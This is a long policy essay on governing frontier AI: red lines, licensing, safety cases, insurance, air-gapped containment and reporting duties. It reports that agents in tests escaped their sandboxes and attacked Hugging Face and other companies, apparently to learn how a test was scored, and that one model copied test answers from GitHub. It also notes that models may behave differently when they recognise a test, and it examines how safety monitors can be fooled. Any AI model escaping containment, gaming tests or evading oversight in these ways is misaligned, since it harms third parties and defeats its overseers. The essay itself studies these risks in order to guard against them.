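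A ban on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks gives an authority time to act before anyone is harmed. It would also take useful tools away from defenders, because a model that can find a weakness in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it. A ban on only the attacks themselves lets defenders keep these tools, but an authority might not learn of a violation until it sees the damage.

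The red line on self-improvement raises a different problem, because a person can approve work without examining it. Anthropic's count of AI-led research covers work done under high-level human supervision, so the company could say that a person approved it. If one employee approves a thousand changes a day to the next model, nobody has really examined them, but the developer still has a record of explicit human approval for each. A regulator would need to define how much attention counts as approval.

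The Dialogues have kept the Beijing red lines and built on them. In Venice, the scientists added thresholds and a procedure for showing that a system does not cross the lines. At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, they called for red lines and research on systems that are safe by design, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. The fifth Dialogue's narrower London Declaration asks states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

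The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 asks governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The agreement would build on existing treaties and companies' voluntary commitments, and would hold all providers of advanced AI to the same thresholds. The call leaves governments to negotiate the lines, which made it easier for people with different views to sign. Agreement is harder to reach on specific lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas, from manipulation and children's safety to autonomous weapons, and cautions that its specific lines do not have the participants' full consensus. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong expects the placement of red lines to remain partly political even with better technical checks.

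Red lines also need an enforcer. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told reporters at the launch of the Global Call that company policies "fall short for real enforcement" and that an independent global institution "with teeth" would eventually have to take over, according to a report on thevergetoday.pages.dev. A developer can easily shut down "all copies" of a model if it holds the only ones. Once the weights have been published or stolen, neither the developer nor an authority can reach every machine that runs the model, so open-weight models have to be checked before publication.

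### Thresholds that act before the line

The scientists support thresholds because people can agree on them without agreeing about AI's future. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Someone who shares LeCun's doubts could accept such a rule, because if he is right, developers will never reach the milestone and the rule will place little burden on them.

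In the meantime, the paper asked companies to make "if-then" commitments, in which a developer names the safety measures it will take if it finds a specific dangerous capability in its model. It also called for outsiders to scrutinise these commitments and for regulators to use the best of them in writing standards for every company.

The Venice statement's recommendations, which Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, place early-warning thresholds some distance before the red lines. A model below these thresholds needs only limited testing. Once a model crosses them, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before any further training or deployment.

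How early the warning has to come depends on how fast models improve and how fast the authority works. Suppose the red line is at 100 points on some test, scores double every three months, and an authority needs six months to investigate and issue an order. A model could double its score twice in that time, so the warning level has to be 25 or lower. If automated research cut the doubling time to six weeks, the warning level would have to be about 6. The rule would then cover many models that pose no danger, and their developers would object with some justification. Even with scores doubling every six weeks, an authority that could act in six weeks could set the level at 50.

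Measurement is another weak point, because a company that wants to avoid the duties has a strong incentive to test its models less rigorously, or to stop testing when a score gets close to the threshold.

### Who has to prove what

A licensing requirement removes the incentive to avoid testing, because an untested model stays illegal, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. At the 2023 Dialogue, Bengio asked developers to demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying a system, and Russell added that "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Two years later, when reporters asked about the Global Call, Russell said companies could comply by not building human-level AI until they knew how to make it safe.

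Bengio made the proposal more concrete in September 2026. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that developers must show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". He wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. The duty to prove safety would also apply to companies that host frontier systems, which would give the authority a second company to hold responsible. A data-centre operator might then refuse to run an unlicensed model to protect itself.

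Hinton bases his proposal on the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He told The Guardian that companies should have to give an independent authority very good statistical evidence that a model does "more good than harm before it is released", according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. Libnanews dates the interview to 3 November 2026 and describes an international authority, whereas Tom's Guide describes a federal agency. Hinton had made a similar proposal a month earlier on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. The idea had come up at a closed briefing for U.S. senators that he attended, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the podcast.

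Hinton's example is thalidomide, a drug from the 1950s that caused severe birth defects. He says technology companies want society to treat AI the same way, by letting them release products and suing them afterwards. The history supports him. When the FDA's reviewer Frances Kelsey first declined to approve thalidomide in 1960, nobody had shown that it harmed babies, so she would have had to approve it if she had needed proof of danger. She refused because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was inadequate, and the United States escaped most of the harm that the drug did elsewhere.

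Hinton and Bengio would apply different tests at different times. Hinton's authority would weigh benefits against harms, so it could approve a model with a small chance of causing a disaster if the model was also expected to bring great advances in medicine. Bengio told the Security Council that nobody should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, which leaves much less room for weighing benefits against that risk. Hinton's test would also take place before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so an authority that approved only finished products would have had no power over that evaluation. It would also have no power over models that companies use internally to develop their successors. Bengio's requirement to show that training is safe would apply early enough to cover both cases.

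Approval would be expensive. Hinton put the cost of winning FDA approval for a drug at around a billion dollars and said AI should face at least such a requirement, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Leading companies could pay that, but few newcomers could, which strengthens the complaint that licensing protects incumbents. Bengio and colleagues would exempt small, predictable models and low-risk academic research.

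Approval also takes time. The FDA aims to complete a standard review in ten months. If the time horizon that METR measures keeps doubling every three months, it will grow about tenfold in that period. By the end of such a review, the developer's unreleased systems would have long overtaken the model awaiting approval.

A drug also has a fixed composition and an intended use. Libnanews points out that a general AI model can serve many purposes and gain new tools after release, so an approval would have to state which version, uses and conditions it covered. Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, reported that the FDA had approved more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, but that its system does not cover the full range of AI in clinics, especially generative AI. If a regulator that deals only with medicine struggles with general-purpose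 models, a regulator for all their uses would have a harder job.

### What a safety case must contain

The developer's proof would be a safety case, which companies in aviation, medical devices and defence software already write. A safety case identifies what could go wrong, describes the protections, shows that the system will not cross certain red lines, and models the possible outcomes. Bengio and colleagues want its claims to be falsifiable. The Venice scientists also want developers of sufficiently advanced systems to explain their internal incentives and say who is accountable for safety.

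For the model in the cyberattack example, the developer might claim that in any given attempt, an attacker has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it to break into a hospital. The argument could run as follows:

1. A filter on the model's inputs and outputs misses 1 in 100 attack requests.
2. A separate monitor that watches accounts misses 1 in 100 of the attacks that get past the filter.
3. An attack therefore gets past both in 1 of 10,000 attempts.

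An assessor could test each of these claims, for example by hiring hackers to attack the filter and counting how often they succeed. The most vulnerable claim is that the monitor is separate from the filter. If a trick that fools the filter usually fools the monitor as well, perhaps because the developer built both from the same model, the monitor adds almost no protection and the combined failure rate is close to 1 in 100. A good assessor would spend more time on that assumption than on the two measured rates.

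One argument for safety cases is that developers know their systems best and governments may not be able to build enough expertise of their own quickly, so developers should do the work of showing that the systems are safe. But someone in government still has to recognise a bad argument, and the developer chooses which evidence to present. Bengio and colleagues propose that governments employ experts and outside auditors to scrutinise safety cases, commission independent tests, and hold developers liable if their safety claims later prove false.

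The standard of proof is just as important. The *Science* paper notes that it is easier to show that a system is safe when its capabilities are limited, so the requirement becomes harder to meet as models become more capable. If researchers never learn to align very capable systems, no honest safety case for them can succeed, and the licence requirement becomes an indefinite ban. Russell seems to accept this consequence. A company that had spent billions of dollars on a new model would press the authority to accept weaker evidence.

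### Why a failed search for danger proves little

Bengio and colleagues say that tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that lacks a capability in the tests may show it in a slightly different setting, or after someone has improved the model with further training or better tools. Yet developers often conclude that a model is safe to release because their tests did not find a dangerous capability.

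Even realistic tests can miss rare failures. If an evaluator runs *n* independent tests and sees no failure, the true failure rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean runs, the model might still fail once in 1,000 uses, which would mean 10,000 failures a day if customers used it ten million times a day. Showing a rate below one in ten million would take about 30 million clean runs.

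In simulations run by Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out an attack that nobody had asked for in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). An evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had about an even chance of seeing no attack. Reducing that chance to 5% would have taken about 46 runs.

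These calculations are valid only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Drugs do, which is why Hinton's statistical evidence works well in medicine. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so even a million clean runs may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use. The *Science* paper therefore calls for large safety margins wherever a decision depends on a model not crossing a red line, and predicts that better tests would allow smaller ones.

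### Insuring against a disaster that has never happened

The compulsory insurance that Bengio proposes would put a price on the risk that remains after approval. A developer with dangerous practices would pay more, or fail to find cover and lose the right to operate. This only works if the law makes developers liable for harm. Bengio and colleagues want them to be liable for harms that they could reasonably foresee and prevent. That would include foreseeable harm from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour they cannot predict, so a developer could not use that unpredictability as a defence.

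Insurers usually set premiums from past claims. They estimate the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size, and add their costs and a margin for uncertainty. They have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. A simple statistical rule for short records estimates the chance of a loss next year as (losses + 1) / (years + 2). After three years without a catastrophe, that chance is one in five, and the expected loss on a $10 billion policy is $2 billion a year. No insurer should trust that figure, because it comes almost entirely from the rule's assumptions.

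A better method is to break the disaster into steps and estimate each one. Suppose an insurer estimates a 50% chance that a company's agents escape from a test environment within a year, a 2% chance that escaped agents then reach a critical system, and a 10% chance that this causes a $10 billion loss. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000, and the expected loss is $10 million a year. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about escapes, but the other two estimates are largely guesswork. If both of those were five times higher, the expected loss would be $250 million a year. An insurer would probably charge a premium near the top of this range, or refuse to cover the worst cases.

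Losses could also come all at once. Fire insurance works because few insured houses burn at the same time, but thousands of companies may run the same AI model, and a single flaw could affect all of them in the same week.

Nuclear insurers faced a similar problem in the 1950s. They had almost no record of reactor accidents and together offered only about $60 million of cover for each reactor. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the U.S. Congress capped the operators' liability and promised up to $500 million of public money on top of the private insurance. This allowed the industry to grow but left the public with most of the risk of a very large accident. Compulsory insurance for AI would probably need a similar cap, which would give developers less reason to prevent losses above it, and no payout could help after human extinction.

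Insurance could still be useful for smaller disasters. An insurer with $10 billion at stake would want to inspect a developer's security and would offer discounts for improvements, perhaps sooner than a government agency could issue rules. But insurers might compete for customers by inspecting less, so a government would need to set minimum conditions for the policies.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

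Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the best-known sets of if-then commitments. In the original 2023 version, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their capabilities. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The new policy relies instead on safety plans (Frontier Safety Roadmaps) and Risk Reports.

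Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections determine the pace of development. It also said its capability levels had been harder to apply than expected, because tests often left it unclear whether a model had reached one.

The competitive argument is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it is reasonable if rivals would carry on. But it applies in nearly every situation where the pledge would have mattered, since a company with close rivals is most tempted to keep going, so the promise to pause now holds mainly when Anthropic would lose little by pausing.

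Capability levels are also hard to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements may be correct, because the threshold concerns new weapons specifically. But outsiders have to rely largely on the judgement of Anthropic, which defined the threshold and stood to lose from a different result.

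After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still held back some of its training over the summer and delayed its next model in the autumn. But these were management decisions, and the company would not have broken a promise by deciding against them. The February 2026 change also weakens the plan in the *Science* paper. That plan relies on regulators turning the best company commitments into standards for everyone, and the change left them a weaker commitment to copy.

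### OpenAI releases a model it rates Critical

OpenAI kept its threshold and announced that its flagship model had crossed it. The company's Preparedness Framework has two main danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, the April 2025 version reserves Critical for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It says OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

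On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level of cybersecurity risk, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and two days later began rolling out a restricted version that refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. Only a small group of testers received the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

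OpenAI's justification is that the restrictions keep the dangerous capability from most users. The company also argues, through Pachocki, that people will need stronger models to protect infrastructure. It plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

The threshold did affect what OpenAI released. The company applied its most serious rating to a product it was about to sell and withheld capabilities that some customers would have paid for. A company that cared only about sales would have found a reason to rate the model High instead. Self-imposed thresholds can therefore change what a company does, at least when it can still release most of the product.

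But outsiders can learn little from the rating about whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI wrote the standard for its cyber filters and decided that they met it. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with those filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment, corrupting software that others would install. The result shows how much depends on the filters, but not how often they would have stopped the attack.

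The Beijing wording forbids the ability to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks, so Astra would probably be illegal under it, with or without filters. The Venice proposal would have let a state require independent experts to approve OpenAI's safety case before training continued, and again before the release. OpenAI needed no such approval, and it needs none to loosen the restrictions.

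## Isolating dangerous models from outside networks

Containment limits what an AI system can reach and do in the environment where it runs, however it behaves, whereas OpenAI's filters limit what GPT-6 Astra will do for its customers. A developer that contains a model well depends less on having trained it well, because a misbehaving model can damage only what is inside that environment.

### Sandboxes and air gaps

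A sandbox is a restricted environment for running untrusted software. The software gets its own files and tools and cannot access the rest of the machine. A sandbox can still have an internet connection. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that technology firms have kept theirs offline for a generation to prevent malicious software from doing damage elsewhere.

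In the strict sense, an air gap means that no cable or wireless link connects a computer or network to any outside network. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* uses a looser definition that includes "logical" isolation, where a link exists but software settings block it. People can get those settings wrong, so a logical air gap offers less certainty.

An operator can also limit a system's access to outside networks without cutting it off completely. An allowlist restricts the system to approved outside addresses, and a gateway routes all traffic through a single machine where monitors can inspect it.

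| Does it stop... | Sandbox with open internet access | Allowlist and gateway | Physical air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| an attack on an unrelated company? | No | Yes, if the settings are right | Yes |
| misuse of a website the model may visit? | No | Only if a monitor notices | Yes |
| damage to other machines on the same internal network? | Only if the sandbox holds | Only if the sandbox holds | Only if the sandbox holds |
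| harm from a program that the model wrote and an employee carried out? | No | No | No |

### The breaches of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks (InfoCom, *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές*, 2026). OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. More than 1,200 agents left the test environment, by dpa-AFX's count, and METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). METR concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how the test was scored.

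The Irish Times reported in *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) that the agents took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face. They were loose on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four other services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner.

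Anthropic examined more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies. A testing partner's environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the companies learned of the breach only when Anthropic told them.

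| Developer | Known victims | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and at least four other services | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI five days later |
| Anthropic | Three companies; 15 systems received the package | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Meta | One company | Meta, August |
| Google | Three companies | Google |

The disclosure dates for Hugging Face come from The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*. The number of Google's victims comes from the Wall Street Journal, cited by Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Meta attributed its breach to a testing error similar to Anthropic's. InfoCom also describes a milder case in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around its sandbox's limits and copied test answers from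 the code-sharing site GitHub.

Johnson reports that researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes could have happened over the summer. Anthropic's three incidents work out to about one per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer that ran a million tests a year would cause about 21 incidents, although the true rate depends on how many of the tests were connected to an outside network.

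### What the October letter asks for

On 13 October 2026, scientists from 34 countries published an open letter on containment. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported about 400 signatories that day, and InfoCom counted 499 six days later. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. Almost all the signatories teach at universities, according to Punto Informatico's *Oltre 400 scienziati chiedono la supervisione dell'AI*. One of them, David Lie of the University of Toronto, said they drafted the letter after talking with people in AI and computer security (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

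They make three requests:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should adopt "high-assurance containment systems" immediately and should "initially default to air gapping".
2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safer ways of connecting models to the outside, along with methods of aligning them. The body would also record containment failures.
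3. Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

The signatories also want more alignment research, since a well-contained model may still behave unpredictably. They consider voluntary commitments insufficient. But the letter itself is not binding, and the body does not exist yet.

### The argument for an air gap

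The case for the first request depends on five premises:

1. Some AI models can find and exploit software flaws without human help.
2. Developers cannot reliably predict when such a model will attack something it should leave alone.
3. The software barriers around a model can fail, and the model may find the failure before its operators do.
4. A model with no connection to outside systems cannot attack them.
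5. Until safer methods exist, isolation prevents more harm than it causes.

The breaches support the first two premises. Dangerous-capability tests make the second more pressing. Developers often switch off a model's safeguards for these tests, since they would learn little about what the model could do if it refused every task. *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Allens, notes that OpenAI had reduced the guardrails because the agents were in a sandbox. It advises companies to treat test environments as high-risk.

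Three U.S. agencies accept something close to the third premise. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), they advise developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". (NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA is responsible for civilian cybersecurity.)

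The fourth premise is almost true by definition, but people still carry data across an air gap, bringing in model weights and software updates and taking out results. In 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that had damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant. Somebody probably carried it in on a removable drive. With AI models, harmful code could travel in the other direction. If a company uses an isolated model to write software, it will eventually run that software on connected machines.

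An air gap still makes an attack much slower. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could take thousands of actions without waiting for anybody. Across an air gap, a person has to make every transfer and can inspect the file first. Inspection works well for a table of test scores, but nobody has time to read 50,000 lines of code.

Most of the disagreement concerns the fifth premise, because isolation makes some useful things impossible.

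### Models that need a connection

Many AI products are useful only online. An agent that books flights has to connect to airlines' systems, and even a chatbot that cannot browse the web runs on servers customers reach over the internet. If companies applied the letter's default literally to deployed models, they would have to withdraw cyber-capable models from nearly all customers. The signatories probably do not intend this to last, as they call the air gap an initial measure and want the international body to develop alternatives. But governments could take years to create that body, and the letter sets no end date for the default.

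It would be more practical to keep models offline during training and testing and to give them narrow permissions after release. For models that stay connected, InfoCom explains, the scientists want operators to weigh each permission against how unpredictable the model's behaviour is. An agent that maintains a shop's website, for example, needs permission to change the site, but not to upload packages to public software libraries or contact strangers. If it misbehaves without those extra permissions, the shop may lose its website for a day, but other companies should be safe.

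Some tests also need a network. Insurance Journal reported in August that AI and security firms were debating whether to connect their test environments to the internet to learn what models can do in realistic conditions. They could instead build a simulated internet, with copies of websites and invented companies that a model may attack freely, but this is expensive and models may recognise it as a test. A reasonable compromise would be to run dangerous tests offline and connect a model, with its safeguards switched on, only for questions that a simulation cannot answer.

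Isolation is harder to require of models used for defence. Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the models' guardrails blocked the work. The company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which helped it contain the agents. Hugging Face could have analysed copies of its records on an isolated machine, but a model needs access to the systems under attack to block an attack in progress. A rule could let defenders connect a model to their own network while keeping it off the wider internet.

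The same example shows the limits of any air-gap rule, because anyone can connect an open-weight model to the internet. The rule would prevent accidents at companies that follow it, where the breaches of 2026 happened, but would do little against deliberate attackers.

### What "cyber-capable" should mean

InfoCom describes cyber-capable models as those able to find and exploit software flaws. Most good programming models can do this to some extent, so a rule needs a capability threshold. OpenAI's Critical rating would be too high, because the company gave no model that rating until September, two months after GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

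A regulator could use a test like ExploitGym and call a model cyber-capable if it turns more than 5% of the 898 flaws (at least 45) into working attacks. The 5% is an invented figure. The result would depend heavily on the setup. One copy of a model with simple tools might exploit 30 flaws, while a thousand copies that share their findings might exploit 200. A fair test would therefore use the strongest setup the developer intends to run.

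Nobody knows a new model's score before the test, so the model should stay offline until it passes. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, because they would only need to find out whether the model was connected to a network before it had test results.

Even a good definition would miss harm that requires no hacking, such as the false murder report that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police. The U.S. agencies use a broader term, "SI control incident", for any significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that breaks its operator's limits. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) The agencies' examples include unauthorised messages and financial transactions. This definition suits incident reports well, but developers cannot use it to decide in advance which models to isolate.

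### LeCun's objection

LeCun, who blames the operators for the Hugging Face attack, did not sign the letter. In an interview for Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he called the agents' sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable". Some security specialists agree. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum, who runs the company Above Security, spoke of "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". Experts interviewed for Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) think established security controls can manage most of the danger.

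The signatories' letter calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Toby Walsh, a signatory at the University of New South Wales, said that basic measures such as disconnecting the test environment and reducing the agents' permissions could have prevented some breaches (Arab48 (2026)).

LeCun's account fits the Anthropic and Meta breaches best, as both resulted from configuration errors. Fortune reported that OpenAI had tried to confine its agents, but they broke out. A better sandbox might have held them, but developers would then need a better one for each stronger model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* expects computer security to take years to become strong enough for this, while AI capabilities advance much faster.

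LeCun is also only partly right that the agents did what they were asked to do. OpenAI asked them to complete test tasks, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Under the U.S. agencies' definition, an agent's uninstructed action can be a control incident even if it exploited a human mistake. The same breach can therefore be evidence of both bad engineering and misalignment.

Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected when Bengio called the Hugging Face attack a "wake-up call" about agents that cheat and deceive. She replied that such language shifts responsibility from the company to its software. She fears that people will treat the incidents as inevitable and rely on alignment research instead of holding developers liable and requiring tests and incident reports. The objection is fair, but Bengio wants those requirements too, so they disagree more about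 how to describe the incidents than about policy.

LeCun and the signatories would both build better sandboxes, but they disagree about whether that is enough. LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incidents, whereas the signatories want an international body, compulsory reports and more alignment research. The disagreement hardly matters for a model that stays offline. Once the model goes online, LeCun's view implies that careful engineering will keep it safe, while the signatories' view implies that some danger remains until developers can predict its behaviour. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They describe a fear among AI safety researchers that agents will learn to reason covertly, which would make such predictions harder.

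### A registry of failures

Walsh compares the proposed registry to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. Anthropic and Meta made similar mistakes, so a shared record could plausibly have helped one company avoid the other's error, but only after somebody noticed the first breach. Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, and the company disclosed them on 30 July (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

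Unlike a plane crash, a break-in by an AI agent at a company can easily go unnoticed, so a developer that never searches its test records will have nothing to report. The duty to report would therefore need to come with a duty to keep and search those records. Otherwise, it would penalise the companies that search most thoroughly.

The scientists want the registry to serve both learning and accountability, but these can conflict because companies share more about their mistakes if they do not expect punishment. American aviation handles this by letting pilots and controllers report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator also offers them limited protection from penalties. An AI registry could similarly publish near-misses anonymously, while still naming the companies responsible for serious breaches.

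Publication also has to wait until the affected companies have repaired the flaw. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days before they publish. The letter's word "eventually" allows such a delay or a much longer one. National laws would have to make the reports compulsory, because the proposed body would have no legal power over a company. Walsh thinks countries could cooperate on reports without adopting the same regulations for everything else.

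### Responses since October

NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on 16 October, three days after the letter. It was not simply a reply, since NIST had already gathered more than 400 participants in May to discuss AI incidents (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The agencies recommend ten practices. They prefer a strict allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for any access an agent needs, and do not ask for an air gap. They also recommend that developers use each test machine only once and prevent agents from communicating in unintended ways.

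Other practices apply after a failure. Developers should be able to shut agents down quickly, and should check that their monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting anything. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that senior managers should approve a restart only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies also want companies to share near-misses, which would give investigators more to learn from than the containment failures alone in the scientists' proposal. But sharing is voluntary, and the agencies ask companies to publish details "where appropriate".

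This approach is easier for companies to adopt because they can continue tests that need a connection. But it also exposes companies to the kind of configuration error behind the Anthropic and Meta breaches, since an allowlist works only if somebody sets it up correctly. For tests with the safeguards switched off, the scientists' air gap seems worth the inconvenience.

In November, NIST announced plans to update its main incident-response guide. It will also convene a group on agent monitoring and containment, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" that would oversee model tests and releases and collect incident reports. The European Union's technology chief told Reuters that the bloc's existing AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI.

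OpenAI and Anthropic, which had paused some of their work after the incidents, told a British parliamentary committee in October how they would respond to official warnings. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if a government agency presented convincing evidence of danger. OpenAI's representative said the company could halt the training or deployment of a model it controlled, but that it does not always control models that other companies host, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. An order to disconnect a released model would therefore have to bind hosting companies as well as the developer.

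## Monitoring AI companies and their models

Someone has to notice that a model is dangerous before anyone can order the company to disconnect it. Some proposals would monitor what developers build, how fast their models improve and what precautions they take, while others would monitor what the models do and how they reason. An authority that monitored only developers or only models could easily miss a problem. For example, a company with excellent safety plans may be running a model that deceives its staff, or a company may be improving well-behaved models much faster than anyone outside realises.

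### What companies would have to report

Companies use their newest models internally before they sell them, so outsiders learn about progress late. Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expect companies to keep their strongest systems for internal use. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks don't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the resulting confusion: Anthropic's own tests suggested that capabilities had been growing faster since its Mythos models, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

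In its September 2026 paper on a possible intelligence explosion, GovAI therefore suggests compulsory, standardised reports. The strictest duties would fall on companies whose systems are best at AI research. GovAI lists four things that they should report:

| What the company reports | What an authority could learn from it | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI systems do | How far people have left the work to AI | Count many trivial tasks |
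| Rate of progress | Whether an acceleration has begun | Leave out the best internal model |
| Division of research spending | Whether extra AI labour produces faster progress | Book the same chips under a different heading |
| Use of AI in high-stakes research decisions | Whether people still make those decisions | Have a person sign whatever the AI suggests |

The spending figures would list separately the costs of human staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Suppose a company doubles the number of AI researchers it runs but leaves the computing power for experiments unchanged. If progress speeds up by only 5%, experiments are probably the bottleneck, and an explosion driven by software looks less likely. If progress speeds up by 60%, an authority has good reason to prepare for one.

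GovAI also proposes that companies report how they oversee their internal systems, how they decide to use them more widely, and what incidents occur. It found that existing reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or do not specify which figures companies must report.

Companies will object that these figures are trade secrets. The figures would not have to become public, because the paper proposes sending them to governments and outside auditors. But an agency that held the research figures of every leading company would be an attractive target for foreign spies and would need security strong enough to keep them out.

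IFP warns against slowing AI without good reason, but it also wants Congress to require transparency about automated research. It favours measures that have few downsides if the risks turn out to be small. Reporting meets that standard better than most safeguards because a company can report its figures and keep training as before.

### Anthropic's index of automated research

Anthropic already publishes one such measure, an index that Favaro and Wright of Anthropic presented in September 2026. The index classifies research work by how much of it Claude does. Its main figure is the share of work that Claude "leads" under only high-level supervision, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

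The main weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude really led 10% of the work, and the rating model wrongly credited it with leading a fifth of the rest, the index would show 28%. But a constant error of this size cannot explain Anthropic's figures, because it would have pushed the February figure far above 1%. To explain them, the error would have to have grown since February, perhaps because Anthropic switched to a rating model more likely to credit Claude or the work became harder to judge.

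An outsider could check this with modest effort. If people rated a random sample of 400 pieces of work from August without seeing the model's ratings, they could estimate the true share to within about four percentage points. They could then rate a sample from February the same way.

An AI's share of the work can also rise without people doing any less. If staff lead 1,000 tasks a month and Claude leads 10, Claude's share is 1%. If staff still lead 1,000 and Claude leads 350 extra experiments, its share is 26%. Whether those experiments matter depends on their results, so an authority would also need to know how fast the models are improving.

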